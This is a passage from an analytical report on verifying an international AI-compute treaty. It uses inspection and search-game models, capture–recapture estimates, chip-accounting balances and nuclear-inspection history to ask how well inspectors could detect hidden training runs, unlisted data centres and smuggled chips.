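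The 32% threshold gives a country just enough reason to comply. If a country cheats anyway, perhaps because it values control over AI more than its rival assumed, it succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even the highest rate of findings that the countries would accept gives only a 49% chance of detection in time.

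These results should not be read as forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Different assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
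| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The agreement also verifies equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Whether cooperation can be supported also depends on the assumed risks. Gan's own simulation of the scenario gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the example. A country that discovered cheating early in the pause would then rather wait than join the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation can then be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

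The model also leaves out false findings, which would presumably make an agreement harder to sustain. It treats a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes it, even though in Gan's simulation the original leader would still be the first to build the most advanced AI. Even when cooperation can be sustained, racing is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

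Gan does not say what kind of monitoring would produce the findings. In the earlier example of site visits, if inspectors make two random visits a month among 40 sites and a secret run stays at one of them, they find it at a rate of 2/40 = 0.05 a month, which is enough to deter in Gan's example until about month 16. If a visit to the right site detects the run only half of the time, the rate is 0.025, which is too low to deter from the first day.

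### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a full ban failed, partly because of this disagreement, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

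Dresher had used the same problem as an example the year before, and his game shows why mathematics could not have settled the dispute. Suppose a country can disguise one test as an ambiguous seismic event, and a successful test is worth 1. The table gives the country's expected gain for invented numbers of events.

| Ambiguous events a year | Loss from detection | Gain with three inspections | Gain with seven inspections |
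|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The four extra inspections remove most of the incentive to cheat when there are 12 events, but they hardly matter when there are 100 and the penalty is small. Better seismometers could reduce the number of ambiguous events, but a cheater's loss from being detected depended on how other countries would react. Even with all these figures agreed, someone would still have had to decide whether an expected gain of 0.36 was low enough.

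Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly. Opponents of a treaty could present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Opponents of the test ban did this with the possibility of muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

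Setting a single required detection probability for all countries would not avoid the problem. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that such a figure can stand in for one state's payoffs, but not for those of several states with different incentives. A probability that deters a country with little to gain may not deter one that expects to win an AI race. IAEA administrators nevertheless tried to manage with technical figures alone, which the statistician Carl Bennett described as looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

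More inspections also carry a political risk, because each visit that reassures one government may reveal another's secrets. Daley warns that fear of spying leads states to restrict access, which leaves more doubt and leads to demands for still more access. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this risk. If the risk of spying doubled the monitoring cost for the countries in the example, they would not sign the agreement.

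## When the site list is incomplete

The guarantees in the site games assume that the evader can use only sites that inspectors know of and may visit. If the evader can use even one site off the list, the guarantees fail, and adding inspections does not restore them. Two bounds show this, and both follow from the earlier games in a few lines. The theory of unknown and growing search spaces comes from operations research, and the facts about data centres and nuclear inspections come from work on verification. The worked examples mostly use invented numbers.

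### The safest site sets a limit

Let β_j be the highest probability with which any inspection plan could detect a run at site j, including a plan that spends every look there. The evader can put the run at site j every time, and the inspectors then detect it with a probability of at most β_j, whatever they do. The value of the game therefore cannot exceed β_j. Since this is true of every site the evader could use,

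value ≤ the smallest β_j

More looks help only if they raise β_j at the safest site. If each look there has an independent 5% chance of success, then β_j = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, and 45 looks raise it to 90%. Inspectors never look at a site that is off the list, so α is zero there and β_j = 1 − (1 − 0)^k = 0, no matter how many looks the budget allows.

The same argument works for games that measure the time until detection. In Clarkson and Lin's game, a searcher who searches only site i takes t_i/α_i on average to find a hider there, and no other plan is faster. The hider can pick the site where this time is longest, so the expected search time grows without limit as α_i approaches zero.

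### The smaller of two values

Inspections are not the only way to learn of a run. Let q be the chance that other sources, such as a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, reveal a run at the evader's best unlisted site, and let V be the value of the game on the list. If those sources reveal nothing about listed sites, the value of the whole game is

min(V, q)

The inspectors can guarantee the lower of V and q by using their best plan for the list. The evader can hold them to that value by using its best hiding plan for the list if V is lower, or by going to the unlisted site if q is lower.

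The next table applies this to the earlier example with five easy and 20 hard sites.

| Chance that other sources reveal a run at an unlisted site (q) | Value with 5 looks | Value with 10 looks | Value with 25 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 11% | 22% | 30% |
| No unlisted site exists | 11% | 22% | 50% |

At q = 5%, the inspectors need an average of only 2.3 of their five looks to make the listed sites as risky for the evader as the unlisted one. The other 2.7 looks add nothing to the guarantee. It makes no difference whether the evader has one unlisted site or a hundred, because it needs only one.

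If tips are just as likely to expose a run at a listed site, inspections add nothing to the guarantee. A run on the list escapes only if both the tips and the inspectors miss it, so its chance of detection is 1 − (1 − V) × (1 − q). This is never lower than q, so the evader does at least as well off the list, and the value is q however many looks there are.

Inspections can still be worth having, because an unlisted site may cost the evader more than a listed one. With five looks and q = 0, a run at a listed site keeps 89% of its value on average, so an evader would use an unlisted site only if the extra cost were less than 11% of the run's value. With 25 looks, the evader would pay up to 50%. If it takes a 20% chance of detection to deter an evader, the 9.1 looks calculated earlier are enough for the listed sites. An evader with an unlisted site will still go ahead unless q is also at least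 20% or the site is expensive enough to make up the difference.

All this assumes the evader knows which sites are missing. Suppose there are 30 identical sites, the list contains 25 of them, and inspectors make five perfect looks. An evader who cannot tell which sites are on the list may as well choose among all 30 at random. The chance of detection is then 5/30, or 17%, the same as with a complete list. Keeping the list secret would therefore help if the omissions were accidental, but not against a government that drew up the list itself.

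### When the inspected party writes the list

An AI treaty would probably start from declarations, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. In the model, this gives the evader an extra move before the game begins, because it decides which sites the inspectors will know about. It can declare every site except the one it plans to use.

Declarations are still useful because they make an undeclared site a violation in itself. Inspectors who find an unregistered cluster above the legal size do not have to prove that it was training a model. This raises α once they are inside, but does not help them find the site.

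Some theory exists for a hider who controls what the seeker knows. In *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) study a hider who builds a network of n places and puts a treasure in one of them. The seeker knows only the entry point. When the seeker visits a place, it sees which other places are linked there and can go to any of those next. One of their examples is police who watch known members of a covert organisation to discover the others. An AI inspectorate could similarly follow records from a known company to its suppliers and landlords.

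The hider wants the search to be long but the treasure to be close to the entry. If the hider has only enough links to connect all the places without loops, its best network is shaped like a palm tree, with a single line of places leading to a cluster of end points. The hider puts the treasure at a random end point, d links from the entry.

1. The seeker must first walk up the trunk, which takes d − 1 steps.
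2. There are n − d end points, all equally likely, so finding the right one takes another (n − d + 1)/2 steps on average.
3. The total is (n + d − 1)/2 steps.

With 25 places and the treasure five links away, this comes to an average of 14.5 steps. The seeker can guarantee the same average by choosing between branches at random and following each one to its end before trying another. A map would not help against this hider, since every end point is equally likely. The problem becomes much harder with one additional link, because the hider can then build a loop as a decoy. The same search method may then take 17.7 steps, although Bloch and colleagues give a more complicated method that comes close to the result for networks without loops.

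Older results also suggest that lacking a map has a limited effect on search time. According to Bloch and colleagues, Gal and Anderson showed in 1990 that a seeker walking through an unknown network can find a fixed target in an expected time no longer than it takes to walk every link once. With a map, the best guaranteed expected time is between half that long and just as long, so lacking a map at most doubles it. Fleischer, Kamphans and colleagues (2004), in *Competitive search ratio of graphs and polygons*, show how to turn certain methods for exploring an unknown place into methods for searching it. Measured against the best possible route, the search method's guarantee is at most eight times worse than the exploration method's.

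The main condition for these results is that a trail leads from the entry point to every hiding place, so that a seeker who keeps going will visit them all. An AI inspectorate cannot rely on this, because a secret data centre may have no link to anything inspectors can see, or inspectors may lack the legal power to follow the link. The theorems also concern the number of steps until success. An inspectorate has a deadline, and the theorems do not give the chance of finding an unlisted site within five inspections.

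### When new sites appear

A list that is complete when the agreement starts can become incomplete as companies build new sites. The number of sites, n, is then a function of time, n(t).

The main theory of growing search spaces comes from submarine warfare. A submarine that torpedoes a ship gives away its position, then flees. By the time a search aircraft arrives, the submarine can be anywhere in a circle that grows every minute. This is known as the flaming datum problem, after the burning ship. Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, tests a standard formula for the chance of finding the submarine. If it can move at speed U, the circle has an area of πU²t² at time t. An aircraft that flies at speed V and sees a strip of width W covers an area VW per unit of time. Dividing the second by the first gives the rate of detection, and adding up this rate from the aircraft's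 arrival at time τ until time t gives

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−(VW ÷ πU²) × (1/τ − 1/t))

As t grows, 1/t approaches zero and the probability of detection approaches a limit below one. Washburn had officer-students play the game on a screen. At one of his settings, the formula gives a 71% chance of detection after a minute and 77% if the search never ends. If the pursuer arrived after 20 seconds instead of ten, the limit would fall from 77% to 52%. The students' results agreed reasonably well with the formula at three of the four settings and fell below it at the fourth, where unskilled pursuers seem to have done badly.

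New data centres do not spread out in a circle, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose inspectors make two random visits a month, each look at the right site succeeds, and a secret project stays at one site for years. Every new site goes onto the list immediately. The chance of finding the project depends on how the number of sites grows from its initial 40:

| Growth in the number of sites | Detected within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Eventually |
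|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 40 more each year | 34% | 66% | 76% | 100% |
| Doubling each year | 35% | 57% | 58% | 58% |

If the number of sites doubles every year and the inspection budget does not grow, nearly all the chance of detection comes in the first few years, because after that the list grows faster than inspectors can work through it.

The table overstates the inspectors' chance of detection because real lists lag behind construction. If a new site could stay off the register until the draft treaty's next 90-day update, a 23-day run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents could start and finish before any inspector knew where to go. The chance of catching it in progress would be q. If evidence lasts six months, inspectors can still find it once the site appears on the register, but with 40 sites and two visits a month the total chance of detection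 falls from 29% to 17%. Requiring registration before any chips arrive would close this gap for honest states.

The submarine games assume that the searcher knows how fast the search area can grow. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, include the submarine's limited battery as well as its top speed. Even with these figures known, they find the full game too difficult to solve and give only upper and lower bounds. They solve a small version with ten positions along a line, where spreading the search evenly over every position the submarine could have reached guarantees at least 93% of the best possible number of detections. This is an argument for an inspectorate to include new sites in the draw on equal terms, instead of waiting until they have an inspection history. However, an inspectorate would know a government's secret building rate less precisely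 than a navy knows a submarine's speed.

### When smaller sites become sufficient

A list can also become incomplete without anyone building or concealing anything. Suppose a treaty lists every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents because a dangerous run needs that much hardware. If the computation needed for the same result falls threefold a year, as in the trend cited earlier, then after about 4.2 years a site with 100 H100-equivalents could complete such a run in the same time. The list would then be missing sites with between 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which were rightly left off when it was drawn up.

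The hiding space grows, and α is probably lower at the added sites. Based on Pilz and Heim's worldwide counts of data centres above 10 MW and above 0.1 MW, an inspectorate that kept its list up to date would have between eight and 90 times as many sites to cover after four years. In the 25-site example, adding 20 more hard sites cuts the value from 11% to 5.8%. If the inspectorate doesn't add them, the value falls to q whenever q is below 11%.

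Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping newly made chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden hardware. They argue that the third would fail first. Monitoring works chip by chip, so a lower threshold makes it more expensive but not impossible. New chips come from a few factories, which inspectors could watch. But hidden hardware gets harder to recognise and easier to place as the amount needed falls. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling.

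A low registration limit delays the point at which a large training run could fit on an unregistered site. If the computing power needed for a run falls threefold each year, a run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take almost six years to fit below the draft treaty's limit of 16. Faster chips would not shorten this period, because the limit counts computing power instead of chips. But they would let the same computing power fit into a smaller building and use less electricity, which makes an unregistered site harder to find.

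No published search game seems to cover a case where the number of hiding places grows because the hidden object shrinks. An inspectorate could recalculate the game's value each year with the earlier formula, using new estimates of the number of sites and of α at each. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise consider fixed sizes one at a time, and leave open how fast the threshold will fall and whether bans on some research could slow its fall.

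### When nobody knows how many sites there are

Inspectors may have only a rough idea of how many sites the evader could use. If they set no upper limit on n, the games give them no guarantee, because the value k/n approaches zero as n grows. *Competitive Search in a Network*, a 2019 paper, avoids this problem for search over distances by dividing the time a search takes by the shortest distance to the hider, so that a distant hider does not make every search look equally bad. A list of data centres has no natural distance of this kind.

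The alternative is to put a probability on the list being incomplete and revise it as the search goes on. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work this out for a letter that is in one of eight desk drawers with a probability of 80% and otherwise somewhere else. If L is the initial probability that the object is in one of n equally likely places, and a perfect search of i of them finds nothing, the probability that it is in one of the others is

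L × (n − i) ÷ (n − i × L)

After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%. The next table applies the same formula to a training run that is known to exist and has an 80% chance of being at one of the 25 identical sites on a list.

| Sites inspected without a find | Chance that the run is on the list | Chance that the next look finds it |
|---|---|---|
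| 0 | 80% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 76% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 24 | 14% | 14% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Each failed look makes it more likely that the inspectors have the wrong list, but it also makes the next look more likely to succeed because fewer places are left. An inspectorate could easily treat the second trend as a reason to keep going and miss the first. With α = 0.5, visiting all 25 sites once without a find would still leave a 67% chance that the run is on the list.

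Inspectors usually do not know whether a run exists. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of no run, a 40% chance of a run at a listed site and a 10% chance of a run elsewhere. If a perfect inspection of every listed site finds nothing, the chance that a run exists falls from 50% to 17%. All of that 17% is the chance of a run at an unlisted site, which has risen from 10%, and repeating the inspection cannot reduce it.

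People who plan searches for a living tend to underestimate the chance that the target is outside the search area. In North America, planners looking for a lost hiker assign a probability to each part of the search area and to "the rest of the world". Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, reports that the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time is that the person left the search area and the planners extended it too late. He gave 32 experienced searchers an invented case of a lost deer hunter. Those asked to consider each way out of the area raised their estimate for the rest of the world from 19% to 22%, while those asked to consider each part of the area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The effect was small and only 11 of the 32 showed it, but it would take an inspectorate little effort to have its analysts write down the ways a site might be missing from the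 list before they judge how complete the list is.

The mathematics also covers when to give up. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, study a searcher who knows neither whether the object is in the area nor how good the sensor is. If there is a 50% chance that the object is there, no search of the area can succeed more often than that, and getting close to that limit takes much more time. In one of their examples, a plan with a 44% chance of success takes 1.2 units of time on average, while one with a 49.9% chance takes 13.3.

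Their remedy is to scatter dummy objects in the area beforehand and count how many the searcher finds. A searcher who keeps finding dummies but not the real object can stop sooner. In the example, this reduces the average time from 13.3 units to 4.3. An AI inspectorate could do the same with test installations. Tests at listed sites would measure α, but learning something about q would require a cooperating government to set up an installation off the list and see whether anyone noticed.

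Any calculation of this kind depends on the starting probabilities. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, a 2026 paper on stationary targets, distinguishes between the chance of success a searcher calculates from its own beliefs and its true chance. It proves that the true chance approaches one under the best search plan if the search continues forever, but this cannot hold for a site the plan never covers.

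An incomplete list is a bigger problem when the target is an evader rather than a lost hiker, because an evader would choose a site for being off the list. An inspectorate that starts with an 80% chance that the run is at a listed site is assuming that the evader doesn't know the list or has nowhere else to go. *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network* (Garrec and Scarsini, 2019) combines uncertainty with a strategic hider. In their game, each link in a network is open or closed at random at every step. Garrec and Scarsini call it a first step towards search games with an uncertain network, and general results are already hard to obtain. But both players know the whole network and the probability that each link is open, so the model doesn't cover an unknown number of unlisted sites that only the evader knows about.

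### Estimating the missing sites from two lists

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. An inspectorate could try the same with two independent lists of sites.

Suppose building permits yield a list of 60 sites and power records yield a list of 50, and 30 sites are on both. The power records have therefore found half of the sites on the permit list. If the lists are independent, they should also have found half of all sites, so there are about 100 sites in total. In general,

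estimated total = (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both lists

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different sites, so about 20 are missing. The estimated total of 100 has a standard error of about eight from random variation alone, by the usual approximation.

Suppose there are also 40 hidden sites that appear in neither set of records. The lists still contain 60 and 50 sites with 30 in common, so the formula still gives 100, although the true total is 140. The standard error doesn't change either, so the inspectors can't tell from the result that 60 sites are missing from the lists instead of 20.

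The estimate is also too low if hidden sites sometimes appear on the lists. Suppose each of the 40 has a 10% chance of being on each list, independently. The lists then contain an average of 64 and 54 sites, with 30.4 in common, and the formula gives about 114. The estimate is low because a site missing from one list tends to be missing from the other. Ordinary sites make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. If the lists tend to cover different sites, for example because each concentrates on a different country, the estimate is too high.

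Real lists of data centres are likely to have the same gaps. Epoch AI's public database now covers 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 GW. Its researchers use satellite images, permits and other public documents. According to 404 Media, they told readers that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. A second team using the same kinds of evidence would probably miss many of the same sites. The two lists would then overlap heavily, which would make the estimated number of missing sites too low.

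Capture–recapture can therefore show that a list is incomplete more reliably than it can show that the list is complete. When hidden sites avoid both lists, the estimate is a rough minimum. An estimate of 20 missing sites means the list is almost certainly incomplete, but a careful evader could still have several sites when the estimate is zero. A third list can reveal whether two others depend on each other, but adding lists does not help count sites that avoid all of them. Other kinds of evidence, such as the number of chips sold, are harder to avoid in this way.

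Even a correct estimate leaves the value of the game at min(V, q), because the inspectors learn from it how many sites they cannot visit but not where those sites are.

### Iraq and the IAEA's wider powers

Nuclear inspectors have already worked from a list written by the inspected party. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and where it is, and the IAEA checks these declarations. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the extent of its secret programme became clear only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

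More visits to Iraq's declared facilities would have raised V, but the weakness was a low q. The main reform to address this was the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its existing obligations. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, trace it to the discoveries in Iraq and to North Korea's activities in the early 1990s. A state that accepts the protocol must declare certain non-nuclear facilities as well, such as buildings next to nuclear ones. The protocol also makes it politically easier for the IAEA to visit suspected undeclared sites, which the agency finds through its own analysis and tips from national intelligence agencies. In the model, tips raise q, and the right to follow them up means that α at an undeclared site no longer has to be zero.

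Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. But there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so the evidence is thin. Detecting three out of three, for example, would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The count also leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered, which is the same problem that hidden sites pose when using two lists. The wider powers apply only in states that have accepted them.

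The comparison with AI is weak because uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which, as Baker notes, makes them unusually easy to track. There are millions of AI chips, and they emit no such signal. However, so few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could plausibly track new ones from the factory, though this would not help them find chips sold before the agreement.

Another difference is that a 23-day training run leaves very little time for a tip to arrive. Baker reports that the secret nuclear programmes that inspectors missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Those programmes needed years and large facilities, which left time for a tip.

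Baker advises starting with a limited system and giving it powers that governments can expand quickly, because every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one. Governments may not expand those powers fast enough. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, while the technologies that help a state build weapons in secret improve more steadily. The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell by two-thirds each year for six years, a run that took 10,000 H100-equivalents at the start would take about 14 at the end, too few to require registration under the draft treaty.

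## Counting chips, using tips and dividing the budget

An inspectorate that cannot list every building might still be able to account for nearly every chip. A government with 1,000 unregistered chips cannot quickly finish a run that needs 10,000, however many unlisted buildings it has. The chip figures in this section come from work on AI verification and export controls. The calculations of how tips accumulate and how to divide the budget are new and use invented numbers.

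### The chip balance

The basic sum is simple:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

The result limits the size of any hidden run:

largest hidden run = chips unaccounted for × FLOP per chip per day × days

One H100-equivalent running at half of peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the register contains 950,000, and owners have proved that they destroyed 40,000. The other 10,000 could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, in the worst case where a single evader has all of them and keeps them all working. The inspectorate can calculate this limit without a complete list of sites, because it does not depend on where the chips are.

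Counting chips is feasible mainly because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

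Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible now and probably for some years. If tracking works, unlisted sites receive no new chips, and the inspectorate only has to find the missing chips that already existed when the agreement began.

Errors in the count matter a lot because the balance is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the inspectorate estimates that factories have made 20.2 million chips, with a standard error of 1%, and that 19.9 million are on the register, with a standard error of 0.5%. The estimated gap is 300,000 chips with a standard error of about 225,000, so the true gap could easily be zero or 700,000.

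An overestimate of production makes inspectors look for chips that never existed, while an underestimate leaves real chips out of the balance. If 1% of the stock fails each year and owners discard those chips without recording it, the apparent gap grows by about 200,000 chips a year. Serial numbers help because inspectors can match individual chips to the register instead of comparing totals. For chips already sold, this works only if manufacturers and buyers kept good records.

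### How many chips are missing

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, a figure based on their judgement.

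An inspectorate can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chip stock. The inspectorate should therefore subtract a chip from the balance only after confirming that it is at a registered site.

One of the biggest cases of alleged chip smuggling illustrates how a balance works. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The balance shows that chips are missing from those sites, but not where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

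The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It reached these figures as follows:

1. From indictments and press investigations, it compiled a list of alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.
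2. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. Its median assumption is that about 25% of the smuggling has come to light, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of about 530,000.
3. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gives about 700,000.
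4. It combined the two results, with more weight on the first.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has been discovered. If the known cases account for 150,000 H100-equivalents that arrived, the total would be about 190,000 with 80% of smuggling discovered and 1.5 million with only 10% discovered. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to tell which total is closer to the truth.

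Two other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on CNAS's and Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

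*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from early December, puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. That would buy roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, close to Epoch AI's median.

Many smuggled chips presumably sit in ordinary Chinese data centres, which China would have to declare if it joined an agreement. But the estimates show that large numbers of chips can leave the official record when buyers want them badly enough, and that outsiders can reconstruct some of what is missing. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to identify three likely routes by which restricted chips reach China.

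### Can governments find 98.5% of the chips?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, is more optimistic. Its recommended deal, Plan A, would have the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, similarly report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

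This is far above the 78% of chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owner. The figures are compatible because Epoch AI has no power to demand records, while Plan A assumes that two governments have agreed to open theirs. However, no government appears to have tried such a count.

The project's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently. Under these assumptions, it gives an 80% probability that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence of it. The 1.5% that Alexander mentions is slightly above the top of this range. China would presumably obtain more if it started earlier.

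In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median estimate for the diverted stock is 1.5 million, before allowing for possible later discovery, and one branch assumes 500,000. About half of the 200 million are used for AI research, so open research in that branch has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret effort. The project therefore expects a secret effort to fall far behind. In Alexander's account, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

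The scenario describes the remaining uncertainty about covert projects as substantial, and many of its authors had different intuitions about them while writing it. According to the scenario, a secret project of this size would very likely be discovered eventually, though this is less certain than the claim that it would progress slowly. The scenario puts the chance that governments will adopt anything like Plan A at only 5–20%.

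### From missing chips to hidden runs

The next table turns numbers of missing chips into the largest run they could complete in a year at half of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents unaccounted for | Share of 20.2 million | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure) | 5% | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 303,000 (the 1.5% in Plan A, applied to this stock) | 1.5% | 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
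| 6,400 | 0.03% | 10^26 FLOP |
| 64 | 0.0003% | 10^24 FLOP |

Even if governments found 98.5% of the chips, the rest could in 39 days complete a run as large as the biggest one known in mid-2026, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP by counting alone, an inspectorate would have to account for all but 64 of the 20.2 million chips, and no count will be that accurate.

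Chip accounting is still useful because it limits the size of a secret project. An evader with 6,400 chips can break the treaty, but it cannot keep up for long with a legal developer that has a million. This limit might be enough if the treaty is meant to stop one country from secretly overtaking another, but not if it is meant to stop everyone from training a model of a certain size.

A limit on chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. In the online discussion of *AI 2040* (2026), one critic argues that researchers will probably discover a far more efficient learning algorithm, which could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would restrict the publication of such research. Others reply that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. *AI 2040* prefers growth in chips to growth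 in algorithmic efficiency because new algorithms, unlike registered chips, can spread to secret projects.

The critic's worry applies even without a sudden breakthrough. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year and the evader kept up with the improvements, 303,000 hidden chips could do in three years what takes 8.2 million today, with no change in the chip balance. An inspectorate should therefore restate its gap each year in terms of what the missing chips can produce.

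*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch each other's chips but not how they would settle disagreements. A chip count would probably cause many. If 200,000 chips seemed to be missing, the governments might disagree about whether the cause was a bookkeeping error or cheating, and with a standard error of 225,000 chips, neither could prove its case.

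The same critic warns that governments able to inspect nearly all chips could also read most of what people ask AI systems to do. One of the scenario's authors answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private.

### How tips accumulate

A secret project needs people and money as well as chips, and either can reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tracking the money spent on chips and other data-centre components, and estimates that this could be ready in under a year. It also suggests tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts with frontier AI or chip-making skills, to confirm that they are not working on secret projects.

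A finished model may provide clues too. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. Such evidence comes only after training, and inspectors may never get it if the evader keeps the model secret.

Treaty designers have given such methods less attention than inspections. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include protection for whistleblowers, and two include monitoring of where researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, including a separate group for covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. This ranking does not give an inspectorate the detection rate it would need for a game model.

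The simplest model treats all tips together as a detector that works at every site, listed or not, with the same chance h of exposing the project each month. After t months, the chance that it has exposed the project is

1 − (1 − h)^t

| Time during which a tip could arrive | 2% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 5 months | 10% | 23% |
| 1 year | 22% | 46% |
| 3 years | 52% | 84% |

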